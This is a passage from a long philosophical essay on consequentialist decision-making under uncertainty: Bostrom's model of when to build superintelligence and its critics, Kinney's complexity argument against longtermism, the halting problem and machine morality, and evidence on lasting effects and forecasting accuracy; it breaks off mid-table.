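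A utilitarian can also object. Forced surgery causes misery and fear, officials abuse the power to order it, and many people with disabilities have good lives. These reasons are strong and probably settle every historical case. But they depend on facts about officials and diagnoses, so a utilitarian has to admit that some set of facts would justify the operation. Most people who condemn these laws today don't think Virginia's mistake was about facts of this kind.

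Counting a smaller group wouldn't have protected her either. Virginia expected to save money on institutions, so the operation also looked good for the community as officials understood it. Only a judgement that started from her own claims would have ruled it out regardless of the savings.

### When to build superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly surpasses humans at almost everything. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

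His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they have 1,400. If it fails, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true when *x* is below about 97%.

The 40 years is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). This is slightly too low, since someone who has reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but using 50 years would still give a limit of 96%. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which Bostrom puts at 0.05–0.08% a year. If nobody aged and the rate stayed at 0.07%, people would live 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. The rate for all Americans in their early twenties has recently been nearer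 0.1%, which would give 1,000 years.

These errors hardly change the result, which is much more sensitive to whether success ends ageing and to how much people care about years in the distant future. Bostrom gives the first and last limits below, and the others follow from the same reasoning.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic figures | 97% |
| 1,000 years after success instead of 1,400 | 96% |
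| 10% chance that medicine gives people 1,400 years without superintelligence | 87% |
| Only a 10% chance that a successful launch ends ageing, and otherwise no gain | 77% |
| Each year of life counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% |

Bostrom's later models let people wait while researchers make the technology safer, and he doesn't present 97% as a risk anyone should accept. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under his assumptions, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them, about 2% of everyone, would have survived the launch. The benefit and the harm are about equal, so waiting longer wouldn't help.

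The 2.5% is too high for short delays, so the model makes haste look better than it should, even for the people it counts. Bostrom gets the figure by assuming that everyone has the same one-in-forty chance of dying each year. With eight billion people, this would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 a day is 62 million a year. Real death rates start lower and rise as people grow old. Roughly fifteen years from now, about 1% of the people now alive would die in a year. With that rate, the best time to launch is after about 17 years, at a risk of 8%.

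The verdict also depends on which living people we count. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying each year and would do best with a launch within months, at a risk of 48%. A healthy 20-year-old can wait nearly thirty years, until the risk is 2% or 3%. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

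If a country counts only its own citizens and a rival is about to launch, waiting may not lower the risk to those citizens at all, and leading may bring them extra benefits. Each country could then rationally launch at a risk that both would refuse if they could agree to wait.

Bostrom leaves future generations and subjects such as digital minds for another paper, and says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. He adds that nobody controls the launch date, and that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful developers or lead to a permanent ban. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then being ready to pause before using it widely.

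### Adding the people who come later

Now suppose another 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity survives, the lowest of the estimates Greaves and MacAskill use. When the risk is 10%, waiting one more year lowers it by a percentage point and saves 10¹² future lives in expectation. Even if each of the 62 million people who die during that year loses 1,400 years, equal to seventeen or eighteen ordinary lives, the total loss is only about a billion lives, and the expected gain from waiting is nearly a thousand times as large.

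Waiting would be worthwhile until the risk from superintelligence fell to about 1 in 10,000, unless something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021) accounts for that possibility in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. If other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting would stop being worthwhile once it lowered the risk from superintelligence by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

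All the rows below start with a risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year:

| Who counts | Years to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| An 85-year-old | Under 1 | 48% |
| Everyone now alive, with Bostrom's constant death rate | 9 | 19% |
| Everyone now alive, with about 1% dying a year | 17 | 8% |
| Later generations too, with other extinction risks | 38 | 1% |
| Later generations too, without other extinction risks | 81 | 0.01% |

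Counting later generations turns a case for launching at a fairly high risk into a case for waiting decades, but it doesn't show that people should never launch. If superintelligence raised the number of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴, total utilitarians who had to choose between launching now and never launching would launch even at a 97% risk. Total utilitarians get a different answer from Bostrom's because waiting is also an option, and a delay takes very little from the far future.

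### The critics

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that leaving the question of future generations to later work lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while readers take it as advice. He also thinks most people would laugh at the idea of accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

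The objection about preferences seems to me the most damaging one within Bostrom's own terms, because it needs no change in who counts. 

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people now alive want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, and that counting only their years of life leaves those wishes out. Oliver Habryka added that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Scheffler expects the same reaction from most people. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and that it is useful to work out what a view implies without endorsing it. Both sides can be right, because people may care less about later generations than about themselves and still refuse to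 risk losing all of them.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 people in every hundred so that the other three can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second, but the model can't account for what is wrong with it because it adds up years regardless of who loses them.

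In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) disagrees with the case for delaying AI. He points out that an asteroid might leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that killed everyone would remain and could build its own civilisation and settle space, so the far future wouldn't be empty. He concludes that the main loss would be the eight billion people now alive, and that we should weigh their deaths against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to lower it by one.

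This fits a count of only living people. One percentage point of eight billion is 80 million lives, while a decade of deaths at the present rate is about 620 million (Barnett says nearly a billion). If 10¹⁴ later human lives also count, one point is worth 10¹² lives and the decade's delay is easily worthwhile. Barnett's argument therefore works only if the AI's successors also count and have lives about as good as those they replace. He thinks it is confused to suppose that only biological minds can matter, but even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the successors' lives would go well.

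He also makes two factual claims that don't depend on any of this. He thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low, and that delay would hardly reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through use. One reader, titotal, answered that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly. The comparison with aeroplanes is also limited, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it as engineers learned from crashes.

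### Facts, and who counts

We can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by asking whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same figures. Most disputes about antibiotics would then end. Better studies could show how far resistance falls when doctors prescribe less, and if a parent and a health planner still disagreed, it would be only about treatments that help the child slightly and harm others slightly more.

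Barnett and a longtermist would agree on more if they knew how dangerous AI was and how much a delay would help. If a delay achieved nothing, both would have less reason to want one. But if a decade's delay lowered the risk by one percentage point, they could accept the same figures and still disagree about whether to delay, because they count different people or different kinds of minds.

The history of eugenics doesn't fit either description neatly. Punnett and Fisher agreed about the arithmetic but drew different practical lessons from it. The historians Diane Paul and Hamish Spencer found that many geneticists who understood the calculation went on supporting eugenics, some because they thought a slow improvement was worth having and others because they hoped to identify the carriers. Including Carrie Buck in the count would not have been enough to protect her, because a planner could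 give her welfare the same weight as everyone else's and still order her sterilization if enough other people stood to gain. Protecting her requires a limit on what others may do to her, and no choice of group supplies that.

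## Whether the hardness results apply to real moral decisions

The estimates for antibiotics and superintelligence each took a few lines of arithmetic, although they covered billions of people. Yet working out probabilities and finding the best plan are both NP-hard or worse in general. Either the short calculations left out something essential, or these problems can still be easy in the cases people face. The philosopher David Kinney leans towards the first view. In *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, he argues that longtermism may be unable to guide anyone's actions, because people may have no feasible way to work out which catastrophes are possible.

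### Kinney's argument

Kinney starts from three premises:

1. **Prevent possible harms.** If an event might happen, there is some loss so large that, if the event would cause it, we ought to take costly steps against it now.
2. **Don't prevent impossible harms.** If an event will not happen, no loss is large enough to justify such steps. It would be terrible if Venus left its orbit and hit the Earth tomorrow, but nobody should spend money on preventing this.
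3. **No efficient algorithm.** There may be no efficient method that takes any theory of how events are related, and any very harmful event, and always correctly determines whether the event could happen according to the theory.

Kinney uses "theory" to mean a Bayesian network, and an event "could happen" if its probability in the network is above zero. He bases the third premise on Cooper's proof that inference in these networks is NP-hard. Considering only catastrophes doesn't help, because if we label the final event in the earlier logic-puzzle network "extinction", we still have to find out whether the puzzle has a solution to know whether extinction could happen.

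Kinney concludes that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can determine in every case whether to spend money on preventing a catastrophe. He also assumes that a principle can guide action in general only if we can efficiently work out what it recommends in any case.

A longtermist who maximises expected value may not care whether a probability is exactly zero. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is worth only 10⁻¹⁶ of a life in expectation, so a donor can treat it as zero. Kinney considers this reply and says that determining whether a probability exceeds a threshold is also NP-hard.

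The puzzle network shows why. Suppose the catastrophe happens if a 1-in-1,000 random draw comes up or if the statements meet all the puzzle's conditions. Its probability is then above 1 in 1,000 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. But with a thousand statements and one solution, the probability exceeds the threshold by only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too little to change any donor's decision.

Rough thresholds are much easier to check. Suppose the donor wants to know whether the risk is at least 1 in 1,000 or at most 1 in 2,000, and accepts either answer if the risk lies in between. A computer can simulate the network 100,000 times, which would produce about 100 catastrophes at the higher risk and about 50 at the lower one. The chance of confusing the two is well under 1%, however large the network is.

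### What sampling costs

Kinney answers that simulation works this well only when there is no evidence to take into account. Suppose thirty clinics have each sent a report that was equally likely to be good or bad. The obvious method is to discard every simulation that disagrees with any of the reports, which leaves only about one in a billion. Cleverer methods often do better, though none is efficient for every network unless P equals NP. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found one that is efficient for networks in which nothing is ruled out or nearly ruled out.

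Kinney points out that even when sampling works, a precise estimate takes many samples. The error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. Ran Canetti and colleagues proved that sampling methods can't in general improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the table, the estimate may miss by more than the stated margin once in 10,000 attempts, and the times are based on Kinney's example of one minute for the first row.

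| Margin of error | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 1 minute |
| 0.025 | 8,000 | 4 minutes |
| 0.005 | 200,000 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.0001 | 500 million | 174 days |

The last margin is 500 times smaller than the first, so it takes 500² = 250,000 minutes. This is slow, but computer scientists would still call it tractable, because the time grows only with the square of the precision. The simulations can run in parallel, so a thousand computers would finish in a little over four hours.

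A margin of 0.0001 is still too wide to be useful for a risk of one in a million. Engineers who study rare failures often divide them into stages. Suppose a catastrophe requires a new germ to appear, spread worldwide and then overwhelm every defence, and each stage has a 1 in 100 chance once the previous one has happened. With 10,000 simulations of each stage, the computer can estimate the overall risk to within about 17%. Simulating the whole catastrophe would take over 30 million runs for the same accuracy. The staged method works only if the stages are known and a simulation can start partway through. Greaves and MacAskill do something similar without a computer when they multiply the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by the fraction of it that spending would remove. The multiplication is easy, but the numbers they multiply are uncertain.

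### From every case to this case

Another objection is that longtermists care about only a few events, such as nuclear war or an AI catastrophe, and so need only a few models. Kinney agrees that this works for climate change, where data support the models, and for nuclear war, where people know what the weapons do. He thinks it fails for AI, because no well-tested model shows that such a catastrophe is possible, and the severity of an event doesn't make its probability easy to compute.

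One reader replied online that forecasters must already use models they can compute, or they couldn't have got probabilities from them. Another gave the example of predicting whether Alexander Lukashenko will remain president of Belarus. A forecaster can start from how long similar dictators have lasted and then adjust for current events, which takes very little computation. Kinney answered that people can state a probability without deriving it from their other beliefs, and that it may contradict those beliefs. He added that a small network with one node for an AI catastrophe would be easy to compute but wouldn't justify the probability it produced.

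That is a fair complaint about evidence, but it would hold even if P equalled NP, because a fast computer can't make an unsupported model accurate.

Kinney also thinks his argument doesn't weaken the case for saving a child who is drowning in front of us. Several readers doubted this, because the rescue has uncertain consequences too, and a Bayesian network of them could be as complex as any other. Kinney replied that we should be more sceptical about unprecedented events that nobody has a good model of. This does distinguish the drowning child from an AI catastrophe, but on the basis of people's experience with such events rather than the computation needed to judge them.

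Even if no efficient method handles every case, it doesn't follow that we have no guidance in this case. NP-hardness describes how the work grows over an infinite family of problems. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but the theorem doesn't imply that finding out is hard. To apply it to a real decision, Kinney would have to show that the decision resembles the hard members of the family.

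Even knowing whether a method takes polynomial or exponential time, we can infer little about how many steps it needs for a problem of a given size. For a thousand items, a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰ steps, while an exponential method that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only about a thousand.

### Hard and easy instances

Computer scientists routinely solve large NP-complete problems. Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of scheduling problems, logic puzzles and route planning. He treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

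The list machine shows how much can depend on details. Suppose we have a thousand numbers and want to find some that add up to a given total.

- If the numbers have three digits, there are fewer than a million possible totals. A computer can record which totals it can reach as it considers each number in turn, which takes about a billion steps.
- If the numbers are random and have 320 digits, as on the machine, nobody knows a quick method.
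- If they are random and have 200,000 digits, a method that Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko published in 1985 almost always finds the hidden selection in polynomial time.

So typical instances can be hard as well as easy, and nobody has surveyed moral decisions to find out which kind they mostly are.

The difficulty of calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network depends mainly on how tangled its connections are. Suppose we can divide a network of a thousand yes-or-no events into overlapping clusters of at most eleven, connected like the branches of a tree. A computer can then list the 2,048 combinations within each cluster and pass the totals on to the next, so the calculation takes about two million steps. If the clusters had to contain 61 events, a single cluster would have over 10¹⁸ combinations.

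A model of how a bed net prevents bites, infections and deaths has few links, so it is easy to compute. A model of how the surviving children change the next thousand years of births would have many interconnected links and be hard to compute, but nobody knows the probabilities it would need either. In practice, a donor is likely to run out of evidence long before computing time. A government choosing among dozens of interacting projects, with decent estimates of how each pair interacts, is more likely to reach the computational limit first.

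### Ranking two acts and finding the best one

A donor who has narrowed the choice to nets or pandemic preparation needs to compare only two expected values. With Stenseke's imagined oracle, this takes two questions, however many other uses the money has. Without the oracle, the two values may still be hard to compute, but the donor doesn't have to search through every combination of projects.

The same difference appears in the two-button example from Lindner and colleagues. It may be hopeless to find out whether pressing the first button is the *best* plan, because that depends on whether anyone can solve the puzzle. But pressing it is obviously better than doing nothing, which earns no points. Classic utilitarians need the hard check to be sure they have acted rightly, but people who just want to do more good than they did last year don't need it.

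A decision-maker can sometimes get close to the best option without finding it. Suppose a charity can fund ten of a hundred equally expensive projects, which gives about 17 trillion combinations. Suppose also that an extra project never does harm, and that each project adds less when more of the others are already funded. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if the charity adds whichever project helps most at each step, it will achieve at least 63% of the best possible value. This takes 955 evaluations. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier example of nets and spraying, because there the extra project did harm.

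### Which results depend on unproved beliefs

Some of the hardness results are proved outright, and others hold only if a widely believed conjecture is true.

| Result | Unproved belief it depends on |
|---|---|
| If any combination of *n* projects can have any value, finding the best can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions | None |
| No program solves every planning problem with an unlimited horizon | None |
| Planning for people who share a goal but have different information can take more than polynomial time | None |
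| No polynomial method exists for exact inference in every Bayesian network, or for the best combination when projects interact in pairs | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial method exists for every planning problem with incomplete observations, or for every utilitarian check of a plan | P ≠ PSPACE |
| No polynomial method finds a Nash equilibrium in every game | Some PPAD problems are outside P |

Stenseke explains the problem in the first row with a salad bar where every mixture of ingredients has its own taste, and partly attributes the difficulty of finding the best salad to P ≠ NP. But if you can only taste the salads one by one, you have to taste them all whether or not P equals NP. The conjecture matters when a short description, such as a score for each ingredient and each pair, determines all the tastes.

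Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, so a proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE. If P equalled NP, utilitarian planning would remain intractable only if P still differed from PSPACE, and nobody has proved that it does.

Kinney says that nothing in his argument applies if P equals NP. He admits that his only evidence that they differ is surveys of experts, the kind of evidence he distrusts when the subject is AI. He concedes slightly too much, because exact probabilities might still be hard to compute if P equalled NP. But a result Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983 implies that good approximations would then be easy to compute, including ones that take evidence into account, and a donor needs only good approximations.

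### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed something stronger than P ≠ NP. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called it reasonable to conjecture that NP-complete problems need exponential time, because fifty years of work had barely improved on trying every possible solution in the worst case. The usual precise version, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned *3-SAT*, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables in which each condition involves three of them. Under this hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

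OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on 26 October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic (2026) published another refutation in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of that refutation on 16 October without human input. Both companies' models found methods that also count solutions, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

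Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's method takes 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)) steps, apart from constants and a polynomial factor. The growth is slower than exponential because the fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1 for a thousand variables, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

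The method will not speed up any real decision. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The refutation does weaken some statements about moral complexity. Stenseke describes problems outside P as ones where the work grows exponentially or faster. That was too strong even before the refutation, since growth can fall between polynomial and exponential, and there is now a method in that range for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Kinney told a reader that, unless P equals NP, even a sped-up copy of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain would need exponentially more time for inference as a network grew. That doesn't follow from P ≠ NP either, and it is now false for many networks. If each event has only a few direct causes and the probabilities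 have a fixed precision, we can rewrite inference as a counting problem whose size grows in proportion to the network, and the new method solves that problem in less than exponential time.

Most of the other claims still hold. Inference is still NP-hard, and the results about PSPACE, undecidability and questions to an oracle did not assume the hypothesis. Fortnow points out that the method gives no new result for the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also notes that results which assumed the hypothesis may still be true, although they no longer have a proof.

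P ≠ NP itself looks about as likely as before. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% when, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture about computations that use only addition and multiplication. He wouldn't guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP will come the next day or in a year. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doesn't expect AI to settle the question soon.

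### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that moral reasoning is intractable for machines that learn their moral principles from data. The argument is based on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Passamonti's example is a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise harm to civilians and respect international law. It is already on course to strike an airbase when civilians gather there. Its program must work out whether striking is still consistent with all three commitments. If the program never finishes, the drone carries on and strikes without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the program will reach a decision, and says that Turing's theorem makes such a machine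 impossible. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he denies that the drone is one.

Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but one that works for this drone could still exist. A program that prints one line and then ends will clearly stop. It is also easy to check that many learned systems will stop, since an ordinary neural network does a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each input. The network will always give an answer, though it may be impossible to understand why it gives that particular one.

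Engineers can also add a timer that makes the drone abandon the strike if the program hasn't finished after two seconds. Passamonti's drone does harm only because its designers made striking the default. If Passamonti objected that falling back on a default isn't a moral decision, the same would apply to soldiers who follow standing orders when they have no time to think. He also claims that a human operator would always decide, but gives no argument for this.

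Passamonti also calls moral reasoning intractable based on a theorem about undecidability. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the difference between intractability and undecidability matters philosophically as well as practically. Passamonti accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, so he has shown at most that some machines might fail to decide in some cases.

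A timer can ensure that the drone decides before it reaches the airbase, but a related and more worrying problem is how to ensure that it decides well. By a theorem of Henry Gordon Rice, no program can determine for every other program whether its answers will always have some interesting property, such as never recommending a strike on civilians. Engineers usually deal with this by writing programs in a form they can check. Fortnow observes that this is harder with neural networks, because people can mostly see only their inputs and outputs.

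## Whether effects last, and how well people have forecast them

Judging an act would take little computing power if its effects died out within a few years, and some consequentialists thought that most acts are like this. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that, as time passes, events depend less on any one act and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences fade like "ripples on a pond", so people can usually ignore them.

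This view conflicts with Lenman's point that once an act affects who is conceived, the differences multiply with each generation instead of fading. But Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, notes that having different people in the future need not make the future better or worse. If a traffic jam today led to an entirely different set of people living in a town in 2300, the town might still have the same number of people, with equally good lives. So even if Moore and Smart are wrong that an act's effects on events fade, they could be right that its effects on value do. They would still need a reason to think that value returns to what it would have been without the act. Ripples fade because water resists movement, but it isn't obvious what would make effects on value fade in a society, or how fast.

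### Later events that cancel an effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models later events that could cancel the difference an act made. Suppose a grant prevents human extinction. Another catastrophe might kill everyone later, after which the grant would no longer make a difference. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved and built a civilisation. Similarly, a later government might repeal a good law, or might have passed the same law anyway.

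If such events happen at a rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), where e is about 2.718. Here are the results for two rates:

| Yearly rate | Still uncancelled after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.0045% | 100 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

Tarsney starts this clock a thousand years from now, because he is interested only in effects later than that. Suppose a grant raises the probability that humanity survives until then by *p*, and each later year with humanity in it is worth *v*. If *r* isn't extremely small, the grant's expected value is about

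*p* × *v* / *r*.

His example is a grant of $1 million. To get a cautious value for *p*, he assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving would rise by one percentage point. The grant buys about two trillionths of that work, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size, *v* is about six billion healthy years of life. The grant is then worth 0.012 healthy years at a rate of 1%, and 1.2 at a rate of 0.01%. The best health programmes in poor countries produce about 10,000 healthy years for the same money. The grant would match them only if the rate were below about one cancelling event in 83 million years.

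Settling space changes the result greatly. If humanity starts spreading to other stars in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time for long periods. The grant then does better than the health programmes if the rate is below about 0.0135% a year. Within some ranges, a rate ten times lower makes the grant ten thousand times more valuable, because the difference lasts ten times longer and humanity reaches a thousand times as many stars.

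Tarsney made most of these assumptions deliberately unfavourable to longtermism. If *p* were 10⁻¹⁰ and each year on Earth were worth a hundred times as much, the grant would be the better choice for any *r* below about 0.6% a year, even without space settlement. He finds *r* the hardest number to estimate. He is fairly confident that it is below 1%, but can't rule out a rate so low that it hardly matters for trillions of years.

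Uncertainty about the rate favours the grant, because most of its expected value comes from the possibility that its effects last a very long time. Suppose a donor expects space settlement and thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. At the lower rate the grant is worth about 330 million healthy years, so its expected value is at least 33 million, thousands of times what the health programmes achieve. But the donor also thinks the grant will probably achieve almost nothing. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may depend on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

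### How many acts have large, foreseeable effects

It is easy to make a difference that lasts but benefits nobody. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will probably still be in a million years. Thorstad argues that few of the options people face have long-run effects that are both large and foreseeable enough to outweigh the short-run ones.

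One of his reasons is that larger effects may be so much less likely that they add little to the expected value. Suppose an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and the chance of saving a billion is far too small to matter. But this depends on the shape of the curve. If an effect ten times as large were only half as likely, each tenfold increase in size would contribute five times as much to the expected value as the one before, and the largest effects would make up most of the total. Thorstad doesn't claim that a bell curve is always right, so he needs evidence that large lasting effects really are rare.

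He also thinks that possible good and bad effects largely cancel when people have little evidence about them. The Romans' destruction of Carthage surely changed history, but even today it is hard to say whether it made the world better. (Greaves's complex cases are the obvious difficulty for this argument.)

People also don't know about many of their best options. Thorstad imagines that history would take a much better path if seventeen particular children were treated for blindness on exactly the right days. A donor with $5,000 can't find those children, so has to choose among perhaps half a dozen charities.

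Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions, and his main example is the search for dangerous asteroids. Since the 1990s, astronomers have mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. They can predict orbits far ahead, and extinction would certainly last. One of these asteroids hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries. If an undetected impact had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and 10¹³ people were still to come, preventing that for one century would save

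10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives

in expectation, at about $42,000 each. Thorstad gives a cost of $7, apparently because he left out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. With 10¹⁴ future people the cost falls to about $4,200, close to the cost of saving a life with bed nets. So the answer again depends on the number of future lives, even though the forecasting is unusually good.

Efforts to make AI or biotechnology safer have less evidence behind them and can backfire. Thorstad mentions that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry more careful, but they may have helped fund the kind of dangerous AI systems they feared.

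This is compatible with much of what Greaves and MacAskill claim, since they were writing about the most important decisions and Thorstad is writing about decisions in general. He disagrees with them about how many of the important decisions resemble the asteroid search.

### Studies of effects that lasted

As evidence that large lasting effects are rare, Thorstad cites economists who study how long the effects of historical events last. They found no statistically significant differences in measures such as population, poverty and consumption between the most and least bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam about half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

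These comparisons can easily miss some lasting effects. If bombing changed a whole country, it changed the lightly bombed districts too, so comparing districts won't reveal the change. A city can also recover because people move there from elsewhere. That doesn't show that the world's population recovered from the deaths, and it was this wider recovery that Alexandrie and Eden doubted.

Other studies find effects that lasted for centuries. Some find that the African regions that lost the most people to the slave trade are still poorer and their people less trusting, and that the introduction of the plough still influences how men and women divide their work. Until 1812, Spain forced men from one part of Peru to work in mines. Melissa Dell found in 2010 that households there consumed about a quarter less than households just outside the area.

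Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred districts may contain only as much independent information as ten. Kelly replaced the historical facts in 27 of these studies with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In many cases the random pattern fitted the modern data better than the real history did. This shows that the statistical tests were too easy to pass, not that the slave trade had no lasting effects. Dell's method of comparing close neighbours is one way to reduce the problem.

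Thorstad adds that most of these events had enormous immediate effects. The slave trade killed or enslaved millions, and anyone could condemn it without knowing how it would affect trust in the twenty-first century. The long-run effects were also much harder to foresee than to find afterwards. Even if the studies of the plough are right, the farmers who first used one could hardly have predicted how it would affect their distant descendants' careers.

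### Predicting lives and attitudes

Single lives, such as that of a child rescued by a donor, are hard to predict even a few years ahead, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used a study that has followed several thousand American children since their births around 2000. Researchers received thousands of facts about the families, covering the years up to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers then checked the predictions of 160 teams against families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

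The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. A simple model with four facts about each family did almost as well as the best machine learning models. The teams also tended to mispredict the same families whatever method they used, so more sophisticated methods alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

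A charity can tolerate this because it usually needs only averages. But averages can also be hard to forecast when they depend on what people think and feel. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams of social scientists looked at past data and made 359 forecasts, each giving monthly figures for the next year. In the second, teams could revise their forecasts as new data came in.

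On average the social scientists did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical rules such as assuming that a figure will stay at its past average or continue along a straight line. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, drew on several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. This suggests that knowing a lot of social theory adds little to knowing the recent trend. The pandemic may have made the first tournament, which began in 2020, unusually difficult. The forecasts may still have been useful, since a straight line can be quite accurate over a year.

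### Nuclear weapons and borders

Over longer periods, expert knowledge has sometimes helped a lot. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked political specialists and other professionals which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They chose these subjects because they change slowly, which would give the forecasters a fair chance. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Within 25 years, the answer was yes for five of 42 nuclear questions and nine of 40 border questions.

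One way to measure accuracy is to pick at random an event that happened and one that didn't, and ask how often the forecasters gave the higher probability to the one that happened. Guessing scores 0.5. These figures come from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators:

| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
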